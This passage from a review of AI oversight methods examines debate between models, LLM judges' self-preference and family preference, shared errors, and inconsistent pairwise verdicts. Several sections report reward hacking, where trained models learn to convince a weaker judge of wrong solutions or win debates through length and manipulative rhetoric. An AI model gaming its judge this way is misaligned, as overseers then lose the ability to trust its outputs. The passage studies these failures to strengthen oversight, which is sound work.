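A program checked each of the debaters' quotations against the story, so they could prove that a passage existed. Compared with debates that allowed both arguments and quotations, accuracy was lower when the debaters could only argue and higher when they could only quote, so the arguments were helping the wrong side. The debate worked mainly by giving the judge evidence it lacked. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story. Verified quotes would do little for the Great Wall contest, where the facts aren't in dispute.

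*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) also reports support for the idea that lying is harder, because models were most persuasive when they defended positions they believed. But a model's beliefs can be false. If one model writes all the arguments in a tree and has absorbed the myth about the Moon, it may argue more persuasively for the myth than for the truth.

### Newer judges that can see the evidence

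*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and a proposed solution, so nobody had hidden evidence to reveal. A critic from the stronger model could agree or disagree with the solution. The paper compared this setup with one in which the judge heard only from the solution's author.

The critic helped in three of five pairings. The judge's score, which averages how well it identifies right and wrong solutions, rose by 14.0 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 15.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 7.3 or 14.0 for Qwen3.5-35B, depending on the prompt. Scores rose mainly because the judges endorsed fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the scores changed by 1.4 and −0.2 points.

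Debate helped in the pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. It failed where the critic was about as good as the judge and the judge did much less checking once the critic had spoken, accepting its objection on trust. The two conditions held or failed together, so five pairings can't show which one matters, though both plausibly do. A critic's counterexample to a program is useful because the judge can work through it and see the program fail.

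These critics were free to agree, but in an argument tree the system assigns an attacker to every statement, true or false. The judge can therefore learn only from an objection's content, not from its existence.

Training a model on the judge's verdicts is a harder test of the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, using verdicts from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the reward. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the model was learning to convince the judge of wrong solutions.

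When a second copy of the model acted as a critic and argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer during training. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward. The slower decline matters more than the small gain at the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

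In early runs, the critic learned to persuade the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. Norman and colleagues found that judges barely prefer longer answers, but this offers little reassurance because ordinary answers weren't written to exploit the judge.

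The evidence against showing a judge only one side at a time is more consistent. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), all 14 judge models were susceptible to persuasive language and often scored incorrect mathematics solutions too highly. The intrinsic strength of an argument in a tree can be inflated in the same way, because the judge scores each argument without seeing an opposing one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found that GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B judged better with a single adviser who was right and much worse with one who was wrong, while debate gave steadier results.

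### People and manipulative rhetoric

People are not obviously better at resisting persuasion. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. Without feedback on their answers, they accepted the position of an always-wrong assistant 48% of the time and that of an always-right one 38% of the time, a difference that was not significant. True positions had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer. However, the experiment had no opponent arguing against the model, and having one is supposed to protect people from being misled.

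In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu and colleagues tested whether having an opponent in the debate is enough to protect a judge from manipulation. Each of 369 people read one of 68 AI-written debates about a detective story and decided, from the debate alone, which of two suspects was guilty. Each of the four stories had one plain debate and 16 in which one side used a manipulative technique. The techniques were repeatedly returning to an opening fact, using logical fallacies, using jargon, and writing at greater length.

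People chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used a manipulative technique, and 49.7% when the second speaker did. The study's main result is half that difference, a shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulative side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, which isn't surprising with about 75 readers each.

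But in the plain debates, 70.8% of readers chose the first speaker, so manipulation by the first speaker brought no visible gain. The shift came from manipulation by the second speaker. Only 72 people read a plain debate, so this pattern may be due to chance.

Three features of the design limit what the 8.6 points mean. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six language models towards the manipulative side, and none away from it. The figure therefore describes rhetoric that had already worked on a model, and typical rhetoric may do less. (For the same reason, the debates can't show how often models fall for such techniques.)

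The opponent's speeches also stayed the same as in the plain debate, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy. An opponent who could respond to it might have reduced the shift. Finally, the longer speeches contained an additional reason and more facts from the story. Lengthening the speeches produced the largest estimated shift, and some readers may have been responding sensibly to the extra evidence.

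Overall accuracy is more worrying, at about 52%, which is close to what guessing between two suspects would give. It was no higher in the plain debates, where nobody used a manipulative technique. The wrong answers were tempting, because the researchers chose as the rival the innocent suspect that readers of the original story blamed most. They also didn't record what people would have thought without a debate. Still, debate did not reliably lead people to the truth here.

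Spotting the manipulation didn't help much either. The 88 people who correctly named the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others who read manipulated debates. But they identified the culprit correctly 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the others. Distrusting a side because of its rhetoric only helps if that side is wrong, and here both sides used the techniques equally often.

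Speaking order appeared to matter far more than rhetoric. People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was larger in the plain debates, at 75% versus 32%. Some studies of models found the opposite, an advantage for the last speaker.

But the order never changed within a story. The true side always spoke first in the stories about a missing quarterback and a diamond necklace, and always second in those about a briefcase and a trophy, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories. Among the 242 people whose explanations the researchers analysed, accuracy was 72% and 66% on the first two stories, and 29% and 51% on the others. If order had no effect, the two easiest of the four stories would still both be in the "true side first" group one time in six. The reported significance level, below 0.001, was calculated as if hundreds of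 readers were independent evidence about order, when there were only four stories.

The six models used for screening showed the opposite pattern on the plain debates. They were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the true side spoke first and in 8 of 12 when it spoke second. Models may respond to order differently from people, but these results don't suggest that the first two stories were easier for everyone.

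Support for the study's most practical suggestion, which is to direct judges towards physical evidence, also varies by story. Overall, people who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. In the necklace story, where heel marks in the carpet pointed to the thief, the figures were 85% and 25%. In the quarterback story, people who cited physical evidence did worse than the rest, at 63% against 76%.

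## Does a model favour its own reasoning, or that of related models?

Developers often have one model both write the arguments in a tree and judge them, because one model is simpler to run than two. The obvious worry is that the model will go easy on its own work. Three effects can make it look that way:

- Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above what its quality warrants.
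- Family preference is the same tendency towards text from related models, such as a smaller model from the same company.
- Shared mistakes make an error look correct, because the author and the judge hold the same false belief. The judge would accept the same error from a stranger.

When one model writes both sides of a contest, as in the system of Wadhwa and colleagues, shared mistakes are a bigger danger than self-preference. Self-preference gives both sides roughly the same advantage, which cancels out when the judge compares them. A shared mistake favours only the side it supports. If the judging model has learned the myth about the Great Wall, it will probably rate the length argument highly, whoever wrote it. Self-preference matters more when different models write the two sides and one of them is also the judge.

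### How a fair judge can seem to favour itself

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and then judges each of its answers against a rival's, where exactly one of the two is right. On the 60 questions it got right, it picks its own answer 54 times. On the 40 it got wrong, it can't tell which answer is right, so it picks at random and chooses its own 20 times. In total it picks its own answer 74 times, although that answer is right only 60 times, which looks like a self-preference of 14 percentage points.

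If an unrelated model is right and wrong on the same questions as the judge, the judge again picks 54 of the 60 right answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones, so that model also gets 74 votes. The judge's votes for wrong answers therefore come from its difficulty judging questions it can't answer, not from favouring its own answers.

Shared mistakes can produce a gap even in this comparison. Suppose the judge solves each problem again, often gets the same wrong number, and picks the answer that matches. It might then choose its own wrong answer in 30 of 40 cases and another author's different wrong answer in only 20, without knowing who wrote either. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* gives this explanation and points out that a person marking their own exam would do the same.

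### Votes for wrong answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, applied the stranger test to four earlier studies of self-preference. They took questions where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and a rival's was better, and measured the probability that the judge voted for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with answers from other models that had also failed the question, and measured the probability that the judge voted for those. If the first probability is higher, self-preference might explain the difference.

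These are some of the results on MATH500 (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions). The averages cover all 11 judges tested on both.

| Judge | MATH500: votes for own wrong answer | MATH500: excess, in points | MMLU: votes for own wrong answer | MMLU: excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48.1% | −1.5 | 53.9% | 2.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 54.1% | 20.0 | 62.0% | 19.3 |
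| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9% | −4.7 | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4% | −3.8 | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 42.7% | 1.4 | 43.2% | 0.9 |
| Average of 11 | 39.4% | 2.0 | 49.1% | 6.9 |

On MATH500, the effect almost disappeared. Seven of the 11 judges had an excess at or below zero (the paper's text counts five), and the excess was statistically significant for only two. On MMLU, it remained significant for seven. Sample size explains part of this difference, since some judges made only 20 to 30 usable mistakes on MATH500.

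The paper's headline result is that the baseline accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference. This is less damning than it sounds, because the original measure counted every vote for an inferior answer. A judge that tossed a coin would have scored 50% before the correction and 0 after it. The percentage points that remain after the correction are more informative, and they are substantial for the larger Qwen models and Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU.

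Larger judges are therefore not clearly safer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) recommends them, along with step-by-step reasoning, to reduce harmful self-preference. On MMLU, Qwen's votes for its own wrong answers fell from about 93 for the 3-billion-parameter model to 31 for the 72-billion-parameter model, because the larger model made fewer mistakes. But the number of votes above the baseline rose from about 5 to about 10. Roytburg and colleagues also found that reasoning had inconsistent effects and increased self-preference in some Qwen models.

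The excess might still come from repeated mistakes, as in the example of the judge that solves each problem again. To check, the researchers kept only the substitute answers that made the same mistake as the judge. The results were similar but noisier, so repeated mistakes probably don't explain all of the excess.

### Pairs of equal quality

Many requests have no right answer, so another approach is to compare answers that are about equally good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models respond to 100 everyday requests. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every response from 0 to 10, and two responses counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points.

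Each of the 20 models then judged its own responses against equal ones from other models, in both orders. The researchers counted a win only if the judge picked its own response both times. As a baseline, they subtracted how often the judge picked a designated response both times when neither response was its own.

Eight models favoured their own responses, nine disfavoured them and three showed almost no bias either way. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own most, picking them 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured its own most, picking them 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%.

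The baseline corrects for inconsistent verdicts, but it does not cancel general preferences for length or style, as Yang and colleagues write that it does. It covers ordered pairs, so each response in an outside pair is the designated one as often as the other. A judge with a stable verdict on a pair therefore picks the designated response half the time, whatever style it likes, which makes the baseline about half the judge's rate of stable verdicts. A judge that likes bullet points and writes in bullet points will still appear to favour itself.

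The evidence for some of the negative scores is also weak. For four of the nine models that disfavoured themselves, the baseline was below 11%, so swapping the order changed most of their verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, was stable on about 84% of outside pairs, so it probably does judge its own responses less favourably than the two scoring models do.

The definition of "equal" is the other weak point. It relies on ratings from GPT-5 and Gemini, which had a rank correlation of only 0.66, though the resulting labels matched human groupings 79.8% of the time on deliberately difficult pairs. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrate a model's responses, that model will seem to underrate its own responses when it judges them accurately.

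### Hiding the author's name

If judges favour their own answers because they see their own names on them, hiding the names should reduce the bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 620 clinical questions from practising doctors. Eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers, which appeared in random order without names.

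Each of the eight models ranked its own answers higher, on average, than the other seven did. The average gap was 1.22 positions, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which placed its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the others placed them at about 4.7.

On 200 of the questions, the judges also ranked the answers with the names showing. The effect was slightly smaller, at 1.15 positions compared with 1.24 when the names were hidden, so the judges are responding to something in the text, such as its style or its medical opinions. Removing the scoring criteria from the prompt also made little difference.

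Comparing judges on these figures requires care. Claude Opus 5's moderate 0.97 is close to the largest it could have been, because the other judges already ranked its answers at about 2.0 on average. About an eighth of the overall 1.22 also comes from the other judges, because each judge that moves its own answer up the list pushes the rest down.

The biggest gap is the lack of doctors' rankings, which are not yet available. When GPT-5.6 Sol ranks its own answer three places above everyone else's estimate, it could be right. All eight judges are unlikely to be right about their own answers, but accurate judgement could explain part of any one judge's figure.

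### Why the studies disagree

The three studies use "self-preference" for different quantities:

| Study | Comparison | What can still count as self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and colleagues | The same judge's votes for other models' failed answers | Liking its own style, and some repeated mistakes |
| Yang and colleagues | About half the judge's rate of stable verdicts on other models' responses | Liking its own style, sharing its own beliefs, and disagreeing with the two scoring models |
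| Ansari and colleagues | Other judges' ranks for the same answer | Any standard or belief that favours its own answer, including a correct one |

Whether Llama 3.3 70B favours its own responses depends on the measure and the task. It disfavoured them by 15 points in Yang and colleagues' study. In Roytburg and colleagues' study, it favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points on MMLU and disfavoured them by 4 points on MATH500.

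A judge can check a mathematics answer by doing the calculation, so its preferences matter less. With a medical answer or an everyday request, the judge has to decide how much detail or caution is appropriate, and it presumably applied similar standards when it wrote its own answer. This fits the small effect on MATH500 and the large one in medicine, but not the persistent effect on MMLU, where every question has an answer key. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a persuasive style learned in training may be responsible, but they didn't test this.

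The studies also tested different models. Most of Roytburg and colleagues' judges date from 2024, while Ansari and colleagues used 2026 models. The two OpenAI judges had the largest effects in the medical study, and Yang and colleagues had no OpenAI model among their 20 judges. None of these results gives a figure that applies directly to a contest between two arguments about a factual claim. Such a claim has a right answer, but the judge usually can't check it by calculation.

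### Text from related models

The medical study also measured family preference. The two models from one company ranked that company's answers 1.27 positions higher than the other companies' models did. Ansari and colleagues write that they can't separate this from self-preference, because half of those rankings are of a model's own answers. But their two averages are enough to separate the two effects.

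On average, a model's sibling, the other model from its company, favoured the model's answer almost as much as the model itself did. Suppose a model ranks its own answer *s* positions higher than the six models from other companies do, and its sibling ranks that answer *t* positions higher than those six do. The family result is the average of the two, so (*s* + *t*)/2 = 1.27. The self-preference result compares the model with all seven other judges, including the sibling, so *s* − *t*/7 = 1.22. Solving these gives *s* ≈ 1.4 and *t* ≈ 1.2.

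*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges prefer responses from their own model family, without letting any judge rate its own text. Judges from four families of open models compared responses to 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. The gap between how often a judge picks its own family and how often it picks others mostly reflects how well its family writes. By that measure, Qwen had a preference of 16 points and Yi, the weakest family, had none.

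Comparing different judges' verdicts on the same family's text solves the problem. Qwen's judge gave Qwen's responses 62.0% of the available points, and the other judges gave them 54.4%. Yi's judge gave Yi's responses 49.7%, and the others gave them 42.1%. Both judges therefore favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points. Llama's judge did so by 3.4 points and Gemma's by 8.4, and the average across the four was 6.7.

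Judges may favour text from related models because it is more familiar. On average, they assigned about twice the probability to each token in their own family's responses as to tokens in other families' responses. When the researchers accounted for this difference in their statistical model, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes the preference, because a third factor, such as shared standards for what a good answer contains, could make a response both more predictable to a judge and more likely to be preferred.

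Other studies find weaker or mixed effects:

- Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores to control for quality and estimated separate bonuses for a judge's own text and its family's. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed both bonuses, two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked itself down. All three human raters agreed 81% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was low, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, so the human scores may have missed some real differences in quality.
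- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a family preference of 3.8 points for Gemma and 2.6 for Llama, but −2.8 for Qwen.
- Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found only a slight preference for stories from the judge's own family.
- Among judges of images and text, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a preference in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models.

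Family preference is common, then, but nobody can assume its size or even its direction for a particular judge.

### Mistakes that different models share

A judge from another company may still make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the argument. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time.

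Shared training doesn't explain all of that difference. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree on them more than a third of the time. An error in the answer key would also make two correct models appear to share a mistake. But models from the same company agreed with each other more often, which tempting options alone don't explain. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

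Kim and colleagues tested how this affects judging by using a model's own answers as the key for marking other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially related ones, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong.

The same thing happens when a judge marks written answers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges marked free-text answers to exam questions without an answer key. Qwen 2.5 72B marked its smaller relative, Qwen 2.5 7B, correct 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 67% of the time, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (51% against 41%). Across all the judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's got higher marks, even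 after controlling for accuracy. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

How often a judge repeats the author's mistakes depends on how often it is wrong on the same questions and how often it then picks the same wrong option. Suppose a judge errs on 30% of questions, each with three wrong options. If its errors are independent of the author's and spread evenly across the wrong options, it will repeat the author's mistake 10% of the time (0.3 × 1/3). If it instead errs on 60% of the questions the author got wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it will repeat the mistake 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). The judge's overall accuracy could be 70% in both cases.

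### What a separate judge fixes

Using a separate judge removes self-preference by definition, but it removes family preference only if the judge comes from another family. Judging by the medical figures, a judge from the same family would be hardly any better than a model judging itself. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) also suggests that a judge from another family is better. When a second Qwen model checked Qwen 2.5 72B's verdicts on factual questions with a misleading appeal to authority, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 74.0%. GPT-4o did better than the Qwen checker on three of the four biases tested, although it may simply be a better judge.

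That last problem affects much of the evidence for separate judges. In Wadhwa and colleagues' study, accuracy averaged 59.4% when four small models judged their own arguments and 67.6% when Llama 3.3 70B judged them, but Llama was also far larger than the other four.

A fair test would have two models each judge both models' arguments. Suppose a weak model judges 60% of contests correctly when both arguments are its own and 64% when both are a strong model's. The strong model judges 71% correctly when both arguments are its own and 75% when both are the weak model's. Having the strong model judge the weak model's arguments, instead of the weak model itself, raises accuracy from 60% to 75%. Each judge does 4 points better on the other's arguments than on its own, so 4 of the 15 points come from using a judge that didn't write the arguments, and the other 11 come from the strong model's greater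 ability.

Shared mistakes are harder to remove, because a judge from a different company may hold the same false belief. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. The builder of an argument tree can at least measure the overlap by giving the author and each candidate judge a set of claims with known answers and counting how often they accept the same false ones. The most accurate candidate is usually still the best choice, but its mistakes are more likely to match those of a strong author.

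## Do verdicts on many pairs fit into one ranking?

When a statement has two supporting arguments and two attacking ones, the judge compares each supporter with each attacker, and the system has to turn the four verdicts into a strength for each argument. This is easy if the verdicts fit one ranking from strongest to weakest, but they may not, even when each verdict looks reasonable on its own.

### Three logical requirements

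Verdicts that come from a single ranking meet three requirements:

- **Order.** The judge picks the same argument whichever comes first.
- **Negation.** If the judge picks A when asked which argument is better, it picks B when asked which is worse.
- **Transitivity.** If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the verdicts form a cycle, and every ranking contradicts at least one of them.

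The judge that counts words meets all three requirements, so meeting them doesn't show that a judge is good. A judge that always picks the first slot fails on order and negation but can still pass on transitivity. If A always appears before B, B before C and A before C, its verdicts fit the ranking A, B, C.

*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) scores a judge on each requirement. The order score is 1 minus the flip rate, and the negation score is the share of pairs on which the opposite question gets the opposite answer. The transitivity score is the share of groups without a cycle, among up to 1,000 random groups of five items. Five items make 10 pairs, which allow 1,024 possible sets of verdicts. Of these, 120 fit a ranking, so a judge that chose at random would score about 12%.

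Ten models, all old by now, judged the coherence of news summaries, among other tasks. These are the results for six of them:

| Judge | Order | Negation | Transitivity | Transitivity with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.9% | 51.2% | 95.1% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.1% | 48.9% | 91.0% | 65.0% |
| Phi-3-medium | 71.0% | 78.1% | 96.2% | 82.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.1% | 78.2% | 94.8% | 74.0% |
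| GPT-3.5 | 67.5% | 65.8% | 82.5% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek-chat-v2 | 72.8% | 84.9% | 93.1% | 79.4% |

Mistral 7B had one of the best transitivity scores, yet it reversed its answer to the opposite question only about half the time.

When the ten models wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, the verdicts of all ten became less transitive on this task, and average transitivity fell from 91% to 64%. The researchers suspect that the models apply different standards to different pairs when they reason this way. Average agreement with human judges stayed at about 65.5%, so individual verdicts were no less accurate on average, even though they formed more cycles.

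Negating the question also makes models inconsistent when they rank a whole list. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) had five models rank the four options of exam questions, once from best to worst and once from worst to best. GPT-4o's two lists were exact reverses of each other, as they should be, on 45% of questions. The other four models achieved this on 28–34%.

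### How often cycles arise

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges of answers to about 800 user requests. Each judge compared three models' answers in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged its probabilities over the two orders. The table gives the share of requests on which the three preferences were not transitive, counted with and without ties.

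| The three models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart in quality | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Best one far ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Best two close, third far behind | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Most of the headline cases therefore involve ties. The researchers treated an average preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and counted it as a violation if A tied with B and B tied with C but A beat C. *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts this pattern. But a judge with one fixed quality score per answer can easily produce it. If A scores 0.08 log-odds higher than B, and B scores 0.08 higher than C, the judge prefers A to B 52% of the time, B to C 52% of the time, and A to C 54% of the time. The first two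 results count as ties and the third as a win, even though the scores are consistent.

True cycles occurred on at most 2.9% of requests, compared with 25% for coin tossing. GPT-3.5's low rate without ties does not show that it judges well, because at least one of its three verdicts changed after a swap on over 96% of requests. Averaging removes the preference for a slot, and the researchers suspect that what remains reflects other fixed habits, such as favouring length, which lead to transitive verdicts.

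Position bias seems to play a large part. When all three models were close, GPT-4-Turbo had 68 violations, counting ties. All but one were among the 588 requests on which at least one verdict changed after a swap, and the remaining one was among the other 217. Some of this association is probably due to close contests, which produce both changed verdicts and cycles. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias isn't the only cause, but only one request in this test supports that conclusion.

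Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts, instead of judging it in one random order, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17–44%. The reduction was smallest when all three models being compared were close. GPT-3.5's violations increased slightly, because many of its averages became ties. When GPT-4-Turbo reasoned before giving its verdict, its violations rose from 68 to 153, even though fewer of its verdicts changed when the order was swapped.

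Other published rates range from under 1% to 68%, largely because the studies count different things:

- Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles. For coherence, 0.8–4.1% of groups of three formed a cycle, but 33–50% of articles had at least one. Each article has 56 groups of three, so even a low rate reaches many articles.
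- *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports three-way cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5, on long answers to questions.
- Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, report 68% for Qwen2.5-Max. This is the share of responses caught up in a cycle of any length, and a verdict that changed after a swap counted as a tie that could help complete one.

Yu and colleagues also trained a small judge on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts after removing those that conflicted with a consistent order. Its inconsistency rate fell from 64% to 51%, but its agreement with people rose by only 0.6 points.

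### The Bradley–Terry model

A system that wants a score for each argument needs a way to combine verdicts, including contradictory ones. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor *i* one positive number, its strength θᵢ, and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = θᵢ ÷ (θᵢ + θⱼ)

A competitor with strength 0.75 therefore beats one with strength 0.25 three times out of four. The log-odds of a win are ln θᵢ − ln θⱼ. This difference is the quality gap *q* from the model of position bias, with the offset left out. The key assumption is that each competitor has the same strength against every opponent.

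To find the strengths that fit the verdicts best, a program starts with equal strengths and repeats one step:

new θᵢ = old θᵢ × (actual wins of *i*) ÷ (wins the model expects for *i*)

The expected wins are the sum, over all opponents *j*, of the number of contests against *j* times θᵢ ÷ (θᵢ + θⱼ). After each step the program rescales the strengths so that they add up to 1. Wadhwa and colleagues use a slightly different way of writing this procedure for their argument trees.

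Suppose the judge compares the length and width arguments about the Great Wall four times, and width wins three. Both arguments start with a strength of 0.5, which gives each two expected wins. The width argument's strength rises to 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75, and the length argument's falls to 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25. The expected wins are now three for width and one for length, which matches the verdicts, so the strengths stop changing.

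In a three-way cycle, each competitor has one win and one loss. All three start with a strength of one third, which already predicts one win each, so fitting leaves the strengths unchanged. The fitted model gives every contest a 50% chance of going either way. It would do the same if the judge had repeated the same three verdicts a hundred times, so we can't use the strengths to tell a stable cycle from coin tosses.

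A competitor that never loses causes a different problem. If the width argument wins the only contest, its strength rises to 0.5 × 1/0.5 = 1 and the length argument's falls to 0. The gap between them is then infinite on the log-odds scale, and under the model, the length argument has no chance of winning. A 1–0 result produces the same strengths as 100–0. Adding half an imaginary win to each side would turn 1–0 into 1.5–0.5 and give strengths of 0.75 and 0.25.

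In Wadhwa and colleagues' main tests, each claim has one supporter, one attacker and one comparison. Any verdict except a tie gives the winner a strength of 1 and the loser 0, however close the contest was. Their system softens this by blending in the arguments' intrinsic strengths. If the judge declares a tie, the published algorithm records no win for either side, so both strengths become 0 and the rescaling step divides zero by zero.

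With more competitors, estimates on the log-odds scale are finite only if, however the competitors are split into two groups, some member of each group has lost to a member of the other.

The model works reasonably well for leaderboards. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots by comparing every pair, instead of comparing each chatbot with one fixed opponent. They checked the ranking against Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. Comparing every pair raised the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) from 82.1% to 86.3%, so the two rankings agreed on 177 of the 190 pairs of chatbots instead of 173.

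The improvement came from the wider range of opponents, though, rather than the Bradley–Terry model. In a full round robin, where all competitors meet each other equally often, the model gives the same ranking as a simple win count. In Gupta and Kumar's results, the two methods agreed equally well with human rankings for each of the four judges.

### Are the inconsistencies random?

If cycles were only noise around one true ranking, repeating the comparisons would remove them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this with seven open models and four sets of 50 items. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. They compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

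Suppose a judge's choices depend on one score per item plus independent noise. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must then beat C at least 70% of the time. If A beats C only 65% of the time, the shortfall is 5 percentage points. For the test, the researchers averaged these shortfalls and compared the average with simulations of a judge that had a single ranking and random noise.

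The shortfall was larger than in the simulations for all 28 combinations of model and task, even within a single prompt and order. The excess ranged from 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. So for some models, a single ranking is wrong but close enough to be useful.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several rankings, each internally consistent. Suppose it uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two of the three rankings. The majority verdicts therefore form a cycle, although no single ranking contains one.

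To test the idea, they fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings and predicted the results for pairs left out of the fitting. The mixture did as well as or better than a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the car dilemmas. On factual questions, the extra rankings seem to reflect confusion about particular items. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 US cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the one it used most.

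Several rankings can't fully explain the excess shortfall. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the mixture converged on a single ranking, yet the excess shortfall was 7.7 points, among the largest in the study. The researchers acknowledge that noise shared between comparisons could look like several rankings. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) also found that moral choices often didn't fit one scale.

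Gupta and Kumar, by contrast, describe cycles as "sparse noise", because removing them by reversing as few verdicts as possible didn't reliably improve agreement with human rankings. That shows the cycles did little damage to a ranking of eight systems, but they could still be systematic. They were concentrated on certain articles. On one, Mistral Small's verdicts were cyclic for 30% of the groups of three systems, more than coin tossing would produce.

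*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) offers another, weaker argument against a single ranking. In its version of the Bradley–Terry model, the share of three-way cycles shrinks towards zero as items are added. When three small language models ranked homeless households and emergency patients, that share stayed roughly constant. But the Bradley–Terry version assumes the same quality gap between each pair of adjacent items, so each new item widens the range of quality. The experiment instead drew random subsets of different sizes from one fixed population. A random group of three from a random subset is also a random group of three from the whole population, so the expected share of cycles is the same at every subset size, however the verdicts were produced.

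If the inconsistencies are systematic, an argument's measured strength is an average that depends on which arguments it was compared with. Repeating the comparisons would estimate that average more precisely but wouldn't make it better at predicting the verdict on any particular pair.

### When supporters only meet attackers

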